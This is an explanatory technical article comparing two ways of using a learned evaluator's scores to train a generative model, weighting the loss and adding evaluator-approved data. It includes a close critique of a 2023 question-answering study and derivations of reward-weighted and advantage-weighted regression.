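# Weighting a generative model's training loss by a learned evaluator's scores, compared with adding evaluator-approved data

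## Generators, evaluators and two uses of a score

A generative model is a computer program that learns from examples to produce text, images or other output. For a model that answers questions, each example pairs a question with an answer it should learn to give. Good answers are expensive to write, and any large collection contains some bad ones, so researchers often train another model to score whether an output is correct or good. They can use its scores to train the generative model in two ways. In loss weighting, they multiply the loss on each existing example by its score, so that some examples count for more than others. In augmentation, they use the scores to choose which newly generated outputs to add to the training set.

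The generator is the generative model being trained, and the learned evaluator is a separate model that scores outputs. Scores here usually run from 0 to 1.

### How a generator learns from a target

For example, a training set might pair the question "What is the capital of Australia?" with the answer "Canberra". "Canberra" is the target, the output that the loss pushes the generator to reproduce. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Suppose "Canberra" is a single token and the generator currently gives it a probability of 0.2, "Sydney" 0.6, and all other tokens a combined 0.2.

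The standard training loss is cross-entropy. For one position, it reduces to the negative logarithm of the target token's probability, as the textbook chapter *Large Language Models* explains. Here the loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. It would be 0.11 at a probability of 0.9 and zero at a probability of 1.

A gradient step then changes the generator's parameters slightly, in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The softmax function converts the generator's raw scores, called logits, into positive probabilities that sum to one. The derivative of the loss with respect to a logit is the token's probability, minus 1 if the token is the target. So the step pushes the logit of "Canberra" up with a strength of 0.8, the logit of "Sydney" down with a strength of 0.6, and the other logits down with a combined strength of 0.2. The pushes shrink as the probability of "Canberra" approaches 1.

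Longer answers work the same way, token by token. At each position the generator receives the question and the correct preceding tokens, even if it would have written different ones. Training then sums or averages the token losses over the answer, depending on the convention. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that in fine-tuning, the later training of a model that can already write, the loss covers only the answer tokens, so the question serves only as context. Adding log probabilities corresponds to multiplying the probabilities, so the parameters with the lowest total loss also give the training answers the highest joint probability, which is why the method is called maximum likelihood. Saunders (2021) writes out this equivalence in full in *Domain Adaptation and Multi-Domain Adaptation for Neural Machine Translation*.

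This calculation does not depend on whether the answer is true. If an annotator had typed "Sydney", the same step would have raised the probability of "Sydney". *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) restates the standard result that the expected loss is lowest exactly when the model reproduces the true distribution of the data. A generator that fits its data perfectly will therefore repeat the errors in it as often as they occur there.

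The loss also penalizes every wording except the target. "It is Canberra" is a fine answer, but training on "Canberra" alone makes the model less likely to produce it. Saunders says maximum likelihood assumes that the reference sentence is far more likely than any alternative, and connects this assumption with overfitting. An evaluator could help with both problems, since it can flag a bad target and approve a good answer that is missing from the training data.

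### The learned evaluator

An evaluator for question answering takes a question and a candidate answer, sometimes with reference answers, and returns a score s. Its training examples are labeled 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. The loss is again cross-entropy, now over two outcomes. It equals −ln s for a correct answer and −ln(1 − s) for an incorrect one. A score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 if the answer is correct and 2.30 if it is not.

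*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) describes an early and much-copied recipe for training an evaluator. They trained a generator on about 7,500 grade-school mathematics problems for two passes through the data, sampled 100 solutions to each problem, and labelled a solution correct if it ended in the right final answer. They then trained the evaluator on the labelled solutions for one pass. Checking only the final answer meant that nobody had to read the roughly 750,000 solutions, but it also meant that a solution could reach the right number through faulty reasoning and still count as correct. They used the evaluator to pick the best of 100 answers at test time, not to train the generator. This raised performance about as much as a thirtyfold increase in model size.

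Where no program can check an answer, people have to supply the labels, but labeling an answer still takes much less work than writing one. *Learning Answer Generation using Supervision from Automatic Question Answering Evaluators* (Gabburo, Garg and colleagues, 2023), which tried both loss weighting and augmentation, explains the difference by what the annotator has to do. To write a target, the annotator reads the question and the most relevant retrieved passages, then rewrites the passages as one concise answer that stands on its own. A labeler only marks an existing answer right or wrong. One public dataset in the study has 149,513 questions with about 15 candidate answers each, and professional annotators marked every pair, giving about 2.2 million labels. Commissioning that many written answers would probably be impractical. Labeling also makes use of wrong answers, which are poor targets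 for a generator but which an evaluator needs in order to learn to tell right from wrong.

Evaluators have since multiplied. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, sort them by design and by how finely they score:

- A scalar reward model is a language model with an added output layer that returns a single number. Some train on right/wrong labels, others on pairs of answers in which one is preferred.
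- A step-level model, or process reward model, scores each step of a chain of reasoning. It can catch a faulty step that leads to a correct answer, but it needs many more labels.
- A language model acting as a judge writes out its assessment in words and then gives a verdict. It may be a general model with suitable instructions or one with special training.

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, trained judges on 2.5 million examples of five tasks: comparing two answers, finding the faulty step, checking an answer against a reference, checking an answer without one, and giving a whole-number rating from 1 to 5.

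Some of these outputs cannot serve directly as a weight between 0 and 1. One example is the score from a reward model trained on pairs of answers. Under the usual Bradley-Terry formula, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding five to every score would leave these probabilities unchanged, so a single score does not give the probability that an answer is correct, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out. A verdict in words also needs converting, and one common method is to ask the judge whether the answer is correct and use the probability it assigns to the token "yes".

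Whatever the design, testing the finished generator with the same kind of judge that supplied its training signal is circular. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) recommends using a different judge, a held-out set with human labels, or a check that a program can run.

### Weighting, filtering and adding

Write ℓᵢ for the generator's loss on example i. Ordinary training minimises the plain sum of these losses. Loss weighting minimises

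L = Σᵢ wᵢ ℓᵢ

where wᵢ is a number computed from an evaluator's score. The weight multiplies the gradient as well as the loss. In the Canberra example, a weight of 0.5 would halve every push, so that "Canberra" goes up with a strength of 0.4 and "Sydney" goes down with a strength of 0.3. The direction stays the same. A positive weight changes how hard training pulls towards a target, and it cannot replace the target with a better one.

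Saunders notes that giving an example zero weight amounts to ignoring it, and that other weights imitate showing it more or less often. Filtering uses only the weights 0 and 1: wᵢ = 1 if the example's score reaches a threshold θ, and wᵢ = 0 otherwise. Developers commonly filter at very large scale, running classifiers over web documents and discarding the low-scoring ones before training a language model.

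Augmentation leaves the existing losses alone and adds new ones:

L = Σᵢ ℓ(qᵢ, tᵢ) + Σⱼ ℓ(qⱼ, gⱼ)

Here qᵢ is a question and tᵢ is its existing target. The sum over j covers the generated answers gⱼ whose score is at least θ. Each accepted answer becomes a separate target, usually at full weight. If the evaluator accepts "It is Canberra", the generator has two wordings to learn from.

One formula can cover all of these methods. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning for language models, treats fine-tuning as training in which each output counts in proportion to its reward and to its frequency in the data. Ordinary fine-tuning is the case in which every reward equals 1. Several well-known self-training methods also fit the formula, with filtered data that the model generated itself. Because the methods share this formula, it is a poor guide to how they differ.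 They are easier to tell apart by which output the evaluator scores and which output is the target.

| Method | Output scored | Target | Effect of a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | The existing target | The existing target | The example stays in |
| Loss weighting with a quality weight | The existing target | The existing target | The example counts for more |
| Loss weighting with a difficulty weight | The generator's own answer | The existing target | The example counts for less |
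| Augmentation | The generator's own answer | The generator's own answer | The answer joins the training set |

A quality weight rises with the score of the target, and the simplest choice is w = s. A difficulty weight rises as the score of the generator's own answer falls, for instance w = 1 − s, where s is now the score of that answer. The two can be confused because they sometimes give the same number. Suppose the evaluator scores the target "Canberra" at 0.95 and the generator answers "Sydney", which scores 0.05. The quality weight is 0.95, and the difficulty weight is 1 − 0.05, also 0.95. Augmentation adds no example here, because "Sydney" scores below any sensible threshold.

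Later in training, the generator answers "It is Canberra", which the evaluator scores at 0.97. The quality weight is still 0.95 because the target has not changed, but the difficulty weight has dropped to 0.03, so the example now contributes very little to the loss. Augmentation with a threshold of 0.9 now adds a second example for the same question. A difficulty weight therefore concentrates training on questions the generator gets wrong, while augmentation can add examples only for questions where at least one sampled answer passed the threshold.

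### Ranking, error rates and calibration

Ranking ability, one of several separate qualities of an evaluator, is the tendency to score correct outputs above incorrect ones. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct output scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. The AUROC is 1 if every correct output scores above every incorrect one, and 0.5 if the evaluator ranks them no better than chance.

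Error rates are defined only for a fixed threshold. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs that pass, and the false rejection rate is the share of right outputs that fail. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) computes the AUROC from these two rates by moving the threshold across its whole range. Raising the threshold cannot increase false acceptances, but it may increase false rejections.

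An evaluator is calibrated if, among outputs it scores s, a fraction s is correct. Guo and colleagues write that, of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct.

An evaluator can rank answers perfectly and still be badly calibrated. If it gives 0.3 to each of 50 correct answers and 0.1 to each of 50 incorrect ones, its AUROC is 1. But the true frequencies of correctness at those two scores are 1 and 0, so the scores are off by 0.7 and 0.1, an average of 0.4. A threshold of 0.2 would separate the correct answers from the incorrect ones without error, while a threshold of 0.5 would reject all of them. Conversely, an evaluator that gives 0.5 to all 100 answers is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

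Real systems can also do well on one of the two properties and poorly on the other. In *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability*, Song, Li and Liu (2026) used partly written solutions to estimate whether a language model would reach the right answer. On problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, one of their methods lowered the mean squared gap between score and outcome by 0.182 compared with a temporal baseline, but its AUROC was 0.107 below that of the best baseline.

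Much work on evaluators aims only to rank outputs. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that a reward model only has to put outputs in the right order, and *Auditing the Judge* (2026) reports no calibration figure because all its results depend on order. Ranking is a reasonable aim for picking the best of several answers, but it is less clear that it is enough for training, where a weight depends on the score's value and a threshold test depends only on whether the score passes.

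Poor calibration is the easier of the two defects to repair. One can use labeled held-out outputs to fit a curve that maps each raw score to the observed frequency of correct answers. Such a curve never reverses the order of two scores, and *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) includes a proof that it cannot improve the ranking. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives an example in which the direction of a GPT-5 judge's comparisons agreed with the truth 66.3% of the time before calibration and 66.5% after. A more flexible correction that also used other features of the data lowered agreement to 58.8% because it overfitted the calibration set.

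## The 2023 question-answering study that tested both uses

The most direct comparison of the two uses is a 2023 study by Gabburo and colleagues at Amazon and the University of Trento. They trained one generator by loss weighting and by two kinds of augmentation, used a single evaluator's scores for each dataset, and paid people to judge the resulting answers. The simpler kind of augmentation beat weighting by seven to eight percentage points on both public datasets. The result is hard to interpret, partly because the paper's descriptions of which examples the weighting favours are contradictory.

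### The generator and its starting point

The generator answers questions from web text. A retrieval system finds candidate sentences, a ranking model sorts them by how likely each is to answer the question, and the generator reads the question with five candidates and writes one complete sentence. The system generates an answer instead of showing the user the best candidate, which would be simpler, because a web sentence may hold only part of the answer or make little sense away from its page.

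Every method started from a T5-Large model that the group had already trained without human-written answers, as described in *Knowledge Transfer from Answer Ranking to Answer Generation* (Gabburo, Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues, 2022). A ranking model ordered the candidate answers for each question. The top candidate became the training target, and the next few became the input. The questions came from MS-MARCO, a collection of about 800,000 Bing search queries with around ten passages each. The baseline had therefore learned from MS-MARCO before the 2023 experiments began, but not from the other public dataset, WQA (Web Question Answers).

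### The evaluator

The evaluator, GAVA, extends AVA, which Vu and Moschitti (2020) trained to predict whether a person would call an answer correct, given the question and a reference answer. On single answers, AVA reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of up to 74.7%. It was better at estimating the accuracy of a whole question-answering system, with a typical error between 0.02 and 0.09. Training has to rely on the harder task of judging single answers, because a weight or a threshold applies to one answer at a time.

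AVA compares an answer with a single correct reference, which works poorly for a request such as "Tell me a winner of the US Open", where many answers are right. GAVA takes up to five references, each labelled correct or incorrect. *SQUARE* (Gabburo, Garg and colleagues, 2023) describes what appears to be the same evaluator under a later name and explains why an incorrect reference helps. If the question asks for Dwayne Johnson's films of 2017 and the correct reference mentions only *Baywatch*, then "Baywatch and Jungle Cruise" and "The Fate of the Furious and Baywatch" look equally good. An incorrect reference that dates *Jungle Cruise* to 2021 provides evidence that the second is better. On WQA, accuracy was 0.815 with five correct references and 0.833 with a mixture of correct and incorrect ones.

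On generated answers, GAVA's scores correlated with human judgment at 0.690 on WikiQA and 0.671 on TREC-QA, two small public datasets, compared with 0.678 and 0.647 for the older evaluator, AVA. The improvement was larger on sentences copied from web pages, where the correlation rose from 0.632 to 0.676 on WikiQA and from 0.797 to 0.842 on TREC-QA. So GAVA was only slightly better than AVA on generated answers, which are what it would have to score during training.

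The SQuArE paper also gives accuracy and AUROC, which are easier to relate to training. An evaluator trained on WQA classified 84.5% of generated answers to MS-MARCO questions correctly, with an AUROC of 0.773. The 2023 training study also used an evaluator trained on WQA for MS-MARCO. On generated answers to WikiQA questions, the evaluator in the SQuArE paper ranked answers somewhat better, with an AUROC of 0.819, but classified only 69.4% correctly. It was also sensitive to the form of its references, and its accuracy fell to 57.2% on a dataset whose references are short phrases instead of full sentences. An evaluator trained on that dataset reached 89.7%.

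None of these figures measures calibration. When training GAVA, Gabburo and colleagues kept the checkpoint (a saved version of the model) with the highest AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. They trained one evaluator on WQA for both public datasets and another on IQAD, an internal Amazon dataset of about 10,000 questions to the Alexa assistant.

### Static augmentation, dynamic augmentation and loss weighting

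Static augmentation happens once, before training. The baseline generator samples several answers to each training question, the evaluator scores them, and every answer that scores at least 0.9 becomes a new target for the same question and five candidates. Training then uses the ordinary loss on the original and new examples together.

Gabburo's doctoral thesis, *Loss and Reward Functions for Generative Question Answering Systems* (2025), illustrates the threshold with five invented answers to "How do I get from Washington, DC to Alexandria, VA?" Three pass, including "Take the Metro" (0.96) and "Transfer at Rosslyn" (0.91). The two that fail are a suggestion to take a taxi downtown (0.42) and a rambling answer about buses (0.58). "Transfer at Rosslyn" is hardly an answer on its own, so the example shows how a fragment could pass a strict threshold.

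Dynamic augmentation repeats the generation and scoring at every epoch (one pass through the training data), using the current generator. The idea is that a better generator will supply better answers to learn from. The method also pools the five candidates, the original target and the newly accepted answers, and the evaluator scores the whole pool. The top-scoring item becomes the target and the next five become the input.

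"Augmentation" is a slightly misleading name for the dynamic method, which does two things that static augmentation does not. It can replace the original target with a generated answer or a retrieved sentence, and it can put accepted answers in the input, where the generator uses its own earlier output as if it were evidence.

Loss weighting keeps the dataset as it is. For each example the generator writes an answer g, the evaluator gives it a score s, and training minimises

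L = (1 − s) × ℓ(q, t)

where ℓ(q, t) is the usual loss on the existing target t. This is a difficulty weight, so the answer g affects only how hard training pulls towards t. Training never uses g as a target, and a low score doesn't directly lower its probability.

The thesis also gives an example of this. Asked who won the 2022 FIFA World Cup, a generator might write "Argentina won the World Cup", which scores 0.65, or a fuller sentence that also names France as the losing finalist, which scores 0.92. The answers get weights of 0.35 and 0.08. Gabburo labels the first answer "bad", although it is correct. An evaluator that scores detailed answers higher would thus give a question more than four times the weight because the generator answered it briefly.

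The study defines a target as a human-written answer, but it describes WQA as questions and answers retrieved from the web, with labels for correctness. Its version of MS-MARCO consists of sentences that a ranking model selected from passages. The paper does not explain how it chose a target for each question. If the targets were web sentences, weighting could only change how strongly the generator imitated them, while static augmentation could add fluent answers written for the question.

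### What people and the evaluator made of the answers

Five crowd workers, who could see the question and a correct reference, judged each generated answer. The study reports the share of correct answers alongside the evaluator's average score. For MS-MARCO, it used a random sample of 1,000 questions. Amazon's internal results appear only as changes from the baseline.

| Method | WQA: human accuracy | WQA: evaluator score | MS-MARCO: human accuracy | MS-MARCO: evaluator score | IQAD: human accuracy | IQAD: evaluator score |
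|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.655 | 0.409 | 0.775 | 0.770 | – | – |
| Static augmentation | 0.868 | 0.498 | 0.877 | 0.869 | +8.55% | −1.48% |
| Dynamic augmentation | 0.769 | 0.439 | 0.843 | 0.855 | +9.85% | +0.54% |
| Loss weighting | 0.796 | 0.527 | 0.794 | 0.784 | +8.81% | +0.51% |

Static augmentation scores higher than weighting by 7.2 points on WQA and by 8.3 on MS-MARCO. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of each MS-MARCO accuracy is a little over one point, so chance in the choice of questions would rarely produce a gap of 8.3. Weighting's gain over the baseline on MS-MARCO is 1.9 points, about the standard error of that difference, so it may be due to chance.

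Weighting gained 14.1 points on WQA, much more than on MS-MARCO, perhaps because the baseline started from a lower score on WQA. The baseline already averaged 0.77 on MS-MARCO, so if the training questions resembled the test questions, the average weight started at only about 0.23, compared with about 0.59 on WQA. The baseline had also already trained on MS-MARCO sentences, and weighting added no new ones. Static augmentation also gained less on MS-MARCO than on WQA, but it still gained 10.2 points on MS-MARCO, perhaps because it supplied targets that the generator had not yet learned from.

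On the internal dataset, all three methods score between 8.55% and 9.85% above the baseline. Without absolute accuracies or the number of test questions, their ranking is hard to interpret.

The evaluator's scores and the crowd workers' judgments point to different best methods on WQA. Weighting had the highest evaluator score (0.527, against 0.498 for static augmentation), but crowd workers judged fewer of its answers correct (0.796 against 0.868). The two measures also diverged on IQAD, where static augmentation raised human-judged accuracy by 8.55% while the evaluator's score fell by 1.48%. A rising evaluator score with lagging quality is a sign of overoptimization, but weighting did improve human-judged accuracy over the baseline, so the WQA result is at most a hint of it.

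On MS-MARCO, however, the evaluator ranked six generators, including static augmentation at three thresholds, in exactly the same order as people did, with a linear correlation of 0.979. Older measures of similarity to a reference text correlated much less well with human accuracy: 0.679 for BLEU, −0.035 for BERTScore and −0.429 for BLEURT. Oddly, the evaluator ranked the methods correctly on MS-MARCO, which it had not trained on, but wrongly on WQA, which Gabburo and colleagues call the ideal case because the evaluator had trained on it.

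The average scores support the same conclusion. A calibrated evaluator's average score equals the share of answers that are correct. For static augmentation, the average score and the share correct were 0.869 and 0.877 on MS-MARCO, but 0.498 and 0.868 on WQA. Either the evaluator scored WQA answers far too low, or the crowd workers, who had a reference answer beside them, were more lenient than the professional annotators whose labels the evaluator learned from. If the scores were too low, a threshold of 0.9 would have discarded many good answers, and the factor 1 − s would have kept the loss weight high on questions the generator already answered correctly. Static augmentation still did very well on WQA.

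The sample answers in the paper come from dynamic augmentation on MS-MARCO. When asked for the population of Albany, Minnesota, the generator took the figure 2,662 from a candidate sentence that gave it as a 2017 estimate, but wrote that it was the population "at the 2010 census". When asked which layer of the Earth is responsible for its magnetic field, it copied the candidate "The outer core is liquid iron", although another candidate answered the question properly. The first error changes one detail in an otherwise well-supported sentence, so it is probably hard to detect for an evaluator that compares answers with references.

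### Stricter thresholds gave better generators

The study also trained static augmentation on MS-MARCO with two thresholds below 0.9, which helps test whether augmentation won because of a well-tuned threshold.

| Threshold | Human accuracy | Evaluator score | Added examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.877 | 0.869 | 69,557 |
| 0.7 | 0.861 | 0.864 | 84,272 |
| 0.5 | 0.846 | 0.857 | 91,348 |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 removed 24% of the added examples and increased accuracy by 3.1 points. Gabburo and colleagues conclude that the quality of the added answers matters more than their number. The trend supports this, but each step gained only about 1.5 points, which is no larger than the sampling error of the difference. Only the gain from the lowest threshold to the highest exceeds that error. They tried no threshold above 0.9, so the point at which too few answers remain is unknown.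 The threshold could possibly rise a good deal further before that happens, because about three quarters of the answers remained at 0.9.

Even with the loosest threshold, 0.5, static augmentation reached 0.846 on MS-MARCO, compared with 0.794 for weighting. The advantage of augmentation on this dataset therefore does not depend on a carefully chosen threshold.

### Two contradictions in the paper

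The study's introduction describes loss weighting as making the generator "learn more from instances associated with higher GAVA-scoring answers". The formula does the reverse, since a score of 0.9 gives a weight of 0.1. The formula therefore concentrates training on questions the generator gets wrong, while the method described in the introduction would concentrate it on questions the generator already gets right.

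The formula is more likely to be correct than the sentence in the introduction. According to the text around the formula, the aim is to emphasise harder examples, and the World Cup example in the thesis applies 1 − s to actual numbers. The introduction's sentence was probably carried over from the group's previous paper, in which Gabburo and colleagues multiplied the loss by the ranking model's score of the target, so that doubtful targets counted for less. They accurately described this quality weight as making the generator learn more from good targets. According to Gabburo, it raised accuracy on MS-MARCO questions from 79.9% to 81.5%. In 2023 the group changed both the output that the evaluator scored and the direction of the weight, so the old explanation no longer applied.

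Later versions do not clear this up. The abstract of the conference paper that Gabburo and colleagues published in July 2023 mentions weighting the loss by the score, but not whether higher scores increase or decrease the weight. The 2025 thesis repeats the formula and the statement that weighting favours high-scoring examples, and a table of typical errors in the same chapter again describes weighting as focusing on "high-confidence examples". The experiment code would settle the question, and Gabburo and colleagues promised in the 2023 paper to release it.

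The second contradiction concerns the internal dataset, IQAD. In the text, loss weighting has the highest accuracy, 9.85% above the baseline. In the table, dynamic augmentation has that figure and weighting has 8.81%. The thesis reproduces both statements. Either the text names the wrong method or the two rows in the table are swapped. In both cases, weighting is slightly ahead of static augmentation on IQAD, by 0.26 or 1.3 percentage points. The error doesn't affect the large differences on the public datasets, but it means the IQAD results don't support calling either method the winner there.

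The paper also has a smaller inconsistency in a graph of the evaluator's score during training, which is described as MS-MARCO in the text but as WQA in the caption. The graph shows weighting above the baseline throughout, with scores between about 0.70 and 0.75, much closer to the MS-MARCO results in the main table than to the WQA ones.

### What limits the comparison

The evaluator supplied the training signal, determined which version of each generator the group kept, and provided one of the two measures of success, its average score. After each epoch, the group computed the evaluator's score on a development set. They stopped training when the score had not improved for three epochs and kept the checkpoint with the highest score. They used this score because they had found in the 2022 work that the loss on held-out data was a poor guide to the quality of the answers, and that the average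 score from a ranking model agreed better with their own judgment.

All three methods used the same rule for selecting checkpoints, but the rule may have affected them differently. On WQA, weighting scored higher with the evaluator and static augmentation scored higher with people, so selecting checkpoints by human judgment might have changed each method's final accuracy. The human accuracies should still count the most, because they are the only results in the study that do not come from the evaluator.

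Dynamic augmentation scored below static augmentation on both public datasets, but it is a poor test of whether fresh data beats a fixed set because it also changes the inputs and can replace the targets. The lower scores could come from regenerating answers every epoch or from the re-ranking, for instance by replacing a better target with a retrieved sentence. The study did not include a version that regenerated the answers but kept the inputs and original targets unchanged, which would have helped distinguish these explanations.

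The study also lacks a clear control for the extra training. The methods started from the baseline and trained for up to 15 more epochs on MS-MARCO and up to 30 on WQA and IQAD. The paper describes the baseline as the 2022 generator, trained only on MS-MARCO. If the baseline row shows that generator unchanged, part of every gain on WQA may come from training on WQA questions. The training graph plots a baseline over many epochs, so the baseline may have received the same extra training, but the paper doesn't specify this. A run with every weight equal to 1 and no added answers would have shown how much of the 14.1-point gain came from the weights.

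This gap matters less when comparing weighting with static augmentation, since both had the additional training. But weighting reduces the average size of the loss, and the 2023 formula, unlike the 2022 one, has no normalising constant to restore it. This probably matters little, because the study used Adam, an optimiser that rescales its steps according to the size of recent gradients. Static augmentation enlarges the dataset, so each epoch contains more parameter updates. This difference could matter more, and the study did not match the number of updates across methods.

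The study reports no measure of variation between training runs. Two runs of the same method can differ because of the order of the examples or the answers the generator samples, and judging more test questions does not remove this variation. It probably can't explain a lead of seven or eight points on two datasets. The gaps between dynamic augmentation and weighting are less certain. Weighting is ahead by 2.7 points on WQA and behind by 4.9 on MS-MARCO. The 2025 thesis reports the same numbers under the evaluator's new name and adds worked examples, but no repeated runs.

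## Weighting by the quality of the target and weighting by the model's own failure

Quality weights change which of several competing answers the generator becomes more likely to give, whereas difficulty weights change how much of the training effort goes to each question. Under fairly mild conditions, difficulty weights do not change the answer the generator is trained to give.

### What a quality weight teaches

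Let p(t|x) be the share of training targets for question x that equal t, and π(t|x) the generator's probability of answering t. Here t is a whole answer, and all its tokens share one weight w(x,t). The average weighted loss on the question is

L(x) = −Σₜ p(t|x) w(x,t) ln π(t|x)

Write Z(x) = Σₜ p(t|x) w(x,t) for the average weight on the question, and q(t|x) = p(t|x) w(x,t) / Z(x). The values of q sum to one, and the loss becomes

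L(x) = −Z(x) Σₜ q(t|x) ln π(t|x)

Apart from the factor Z(x), this is the ordinary cross-entropy for data in which the targets occur with frequencies q instead of p. Since cross-entropy is lowest when the model reproduces the frequencies in its data, a generator flexible enough to represent any distribution converges to

π*(t|x) = p(t|x) w(x,t) / Z(x)

Suppose that 40% of the targets for "What is the capital of Australia?" are "Canberra" and 60% are "Sydney", and that the evaluator scores them 0.9 and 0.3. Ordinary training would reproduce the 40/60 split. With the linear weight w = s, multiplying each answer's share by its weight gives 0.36 and 0.18, so the generator learns to answer "Canberra" two thirds of the time. The correct answer is now the more likely one, but "Sydney" keeps a third of the probability. An answer that never occurs in the data stays at zero, however highly the evaluator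 would score it.

Many datasets have only one target for each question. In that case q gives the target a probability of 1 for any positive weight, so the weight does not change the ideal solution. A quality weight can still help, because the generator uses the same parameters for many questions, and a low weight on a doubtful target limits the damage to the generator's answers to similar questions. The weighting in the 2022 work by Gabburo's group probably helped in this way, since that work used the top-ranked candidate as the only target.

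### Exponential weights and reward-weighted regression

The effect of linear weighting depends on the ratio of the two scores. If the evaluator added 1 to both scores in the example, the ratio would fall from 3 to about 1.5, and "Canberra" would end at 49% instead of 67%. The effect of an exponential weight, w = exp(R/β), where R is the score or reward and β is a positive constant, depends only on the difference between the scores. Exponential weighting therefore better suits reward models trained on pairs of answers, whose scores are meaningful only relative to one another.

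The constant β is known as the temperature, and it controls how strongly a difference in score counts. For the two answers above:

| β | Weight of "Canberra" relative to "Sydney" | Learned probability of "Canberra" |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 1 | 40% |
| 1 | 1.8 | 55% |
| 0.2 | 20 | 93% |
| 0.1 | 403 | 99.6% |

As β approaches zero, the generator keeps only the highest-scoring target in the data, however rare it is. A small β also has a practical drawback, since a few examples then receive nearly all the weight.

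Exponential weighting of this kind goes back to robotics. In *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, Peters and Schaal (2007) taught simulated robot arms to follow a path. In each round, the robot tries out movements and the algorithm refits the controller, weighting each movement by its transformed reward. The weights must be positive. Peters and Schaal note that linear rescaling is enough when rewards are bounded. For unbounded rewards they used τ exp(−τc), where c is in effect the cost of a movement, and re-estimated τ in every round. In a toy problem, this adaptive τ made learning converge four times faster. The form exp(R/β) comes from a later restatement, in which 1/β replaces τ.

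Repeating the cycle shifts more probability to high-scoring answers, because each round draws its data from the generator that the last round produced. With linear weights, the odds of "Canberra" in the example triple every round, so its probability rises from 40% to 67%, 86% and 95%. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021) proved in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* that this process never lowers the expected reward and converges to the best policy, if all rewards are positive and the policy can represent any distribution. For a single question, their formula implies that each round raises the average score by the variance of the scores divided by their mean, which in the example's first round takes it from 0.54 to 0.70. The average stops rising once all sampled answers score the same. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (2026), which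 restates the result, adds that the remaining gap to the optimum eventually shrinks at least geometrically. These results describe an ideal case, because a neural network of limited size does not meet the assumptions.

Štrupl and colleagues also corrected an error in the 2007 paper, which had claimed that a broad class of increasing transformations of the reward would leave the best policy unchanged. This can fail when the evaluator's scores vary from one run to the next. Suppose answer A always scores 0.6, while answer B scores 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. A has the higher average score, but with β = 0.1 the average weight is about 403 for A and 11,014 for B, so training would strongly favour B. The problem does not arise for a single question if the evaluator always gives the same answer the same score.

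### Subtracting the average score

Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, replaced exp(R/β) with exp((R − V(x))/β). V(x) is the average reward expected for x, and the difference R − V(x) is called the advantage. They derived this weight from a constrained problem, in which the new policy should improve as much as possible on the policy μ that produced the data, while its average Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from μ, a measure of how far two distributions differ, stays below a limit. The solution is

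π*(t|x) = μ(t|x) exp((R − V(x))/β) / Z(x)

where β is now the Lagrange multiplier of the limit, that is, the price of moving away from the data. A tighter limit means a larger β. In practice Peng and colleagues kept β constant, and they capped the largest weights because these could make the gradients explode.

V(x) is the same for every answer to a question, so the factor exp(−V(x)/β) cancels against Z(x). A flexible generator ends at the same distribution with or without this factor, which changes only the total weight of each question. For example, if β = 0.1, one question's two answers score 0.9 and 0.7, and another's score 0.3 and 0.1, then exp(R/β) gives the first question about 400 times the weight of the second. Subtracting each question's average score, 0.8 or 0.2, gives both questions the same two weights, 2.7 and 0.37.

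In simulated control tasks, removing V(x) noticeably lowered performance. The full method averaged 5,813 on a walking task over five runs, compared with 406 for reward-weighted regression, though part of that gap comes from reusing older data. A factor that doesn't change the ideal solution can still greatly affect how a real network performs, and a difficulty weight is such a factor.

### Why a difficulty weight leaves the ideal solution alone

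If the weight depends only on the question, then Z(x) = w(x), and the formula for quality weights gives

π*(t|x) = p(t|x) w(x) / w(x) = p(t|x)

A weight w(x) that depends only on the question cancels, leaving the target distribution p(t|x) unchanged. Up to a constant, the total loss is the sum over questions of p(x) w(x) times the KL divergence of π(t|x) from p(t|x), where p(x) is the question's frequency. Each divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal. If the generator can bring every divergence to zero, doing so minimizes the loss for any positive weights. A smaller generator will make some errors, and the weights determine on which questions it makes them.

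For example, a generator might be too small to tell apart two equally common questions, one with target A and the other with target B. It would learn to answer A half the time if the weights were equal, and 75% of the time if A had a weight of 0.6 and B had 0.2. A larger generator would learn A for the first question and B for the second with either set of weights. Limited training time has a similar effect, because after a fixed number of steps the generator has moved further toward the targets of questions with higher weights.

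The cancellation requires positive weights. Suppose the data contain two good wordings of an answer, the generator always uses one of them, and the evaluator scores it 1. The weight 1 − s is then zero, so training on this question stops before the generator learns the other wording.

Training also has to treat the weight as a constant when computing the gradient. By the product rule, the gradient of wℓ is w∇ℓ + ℓ∇w. The second term would lower the loss by raising the evaluator's score directly, whether or not the generator moved closer to the target. The stop-gradient operation removes this term. If the evaluator scores sampled text, the ordinary gradient does not pass through the sampling step anyway.

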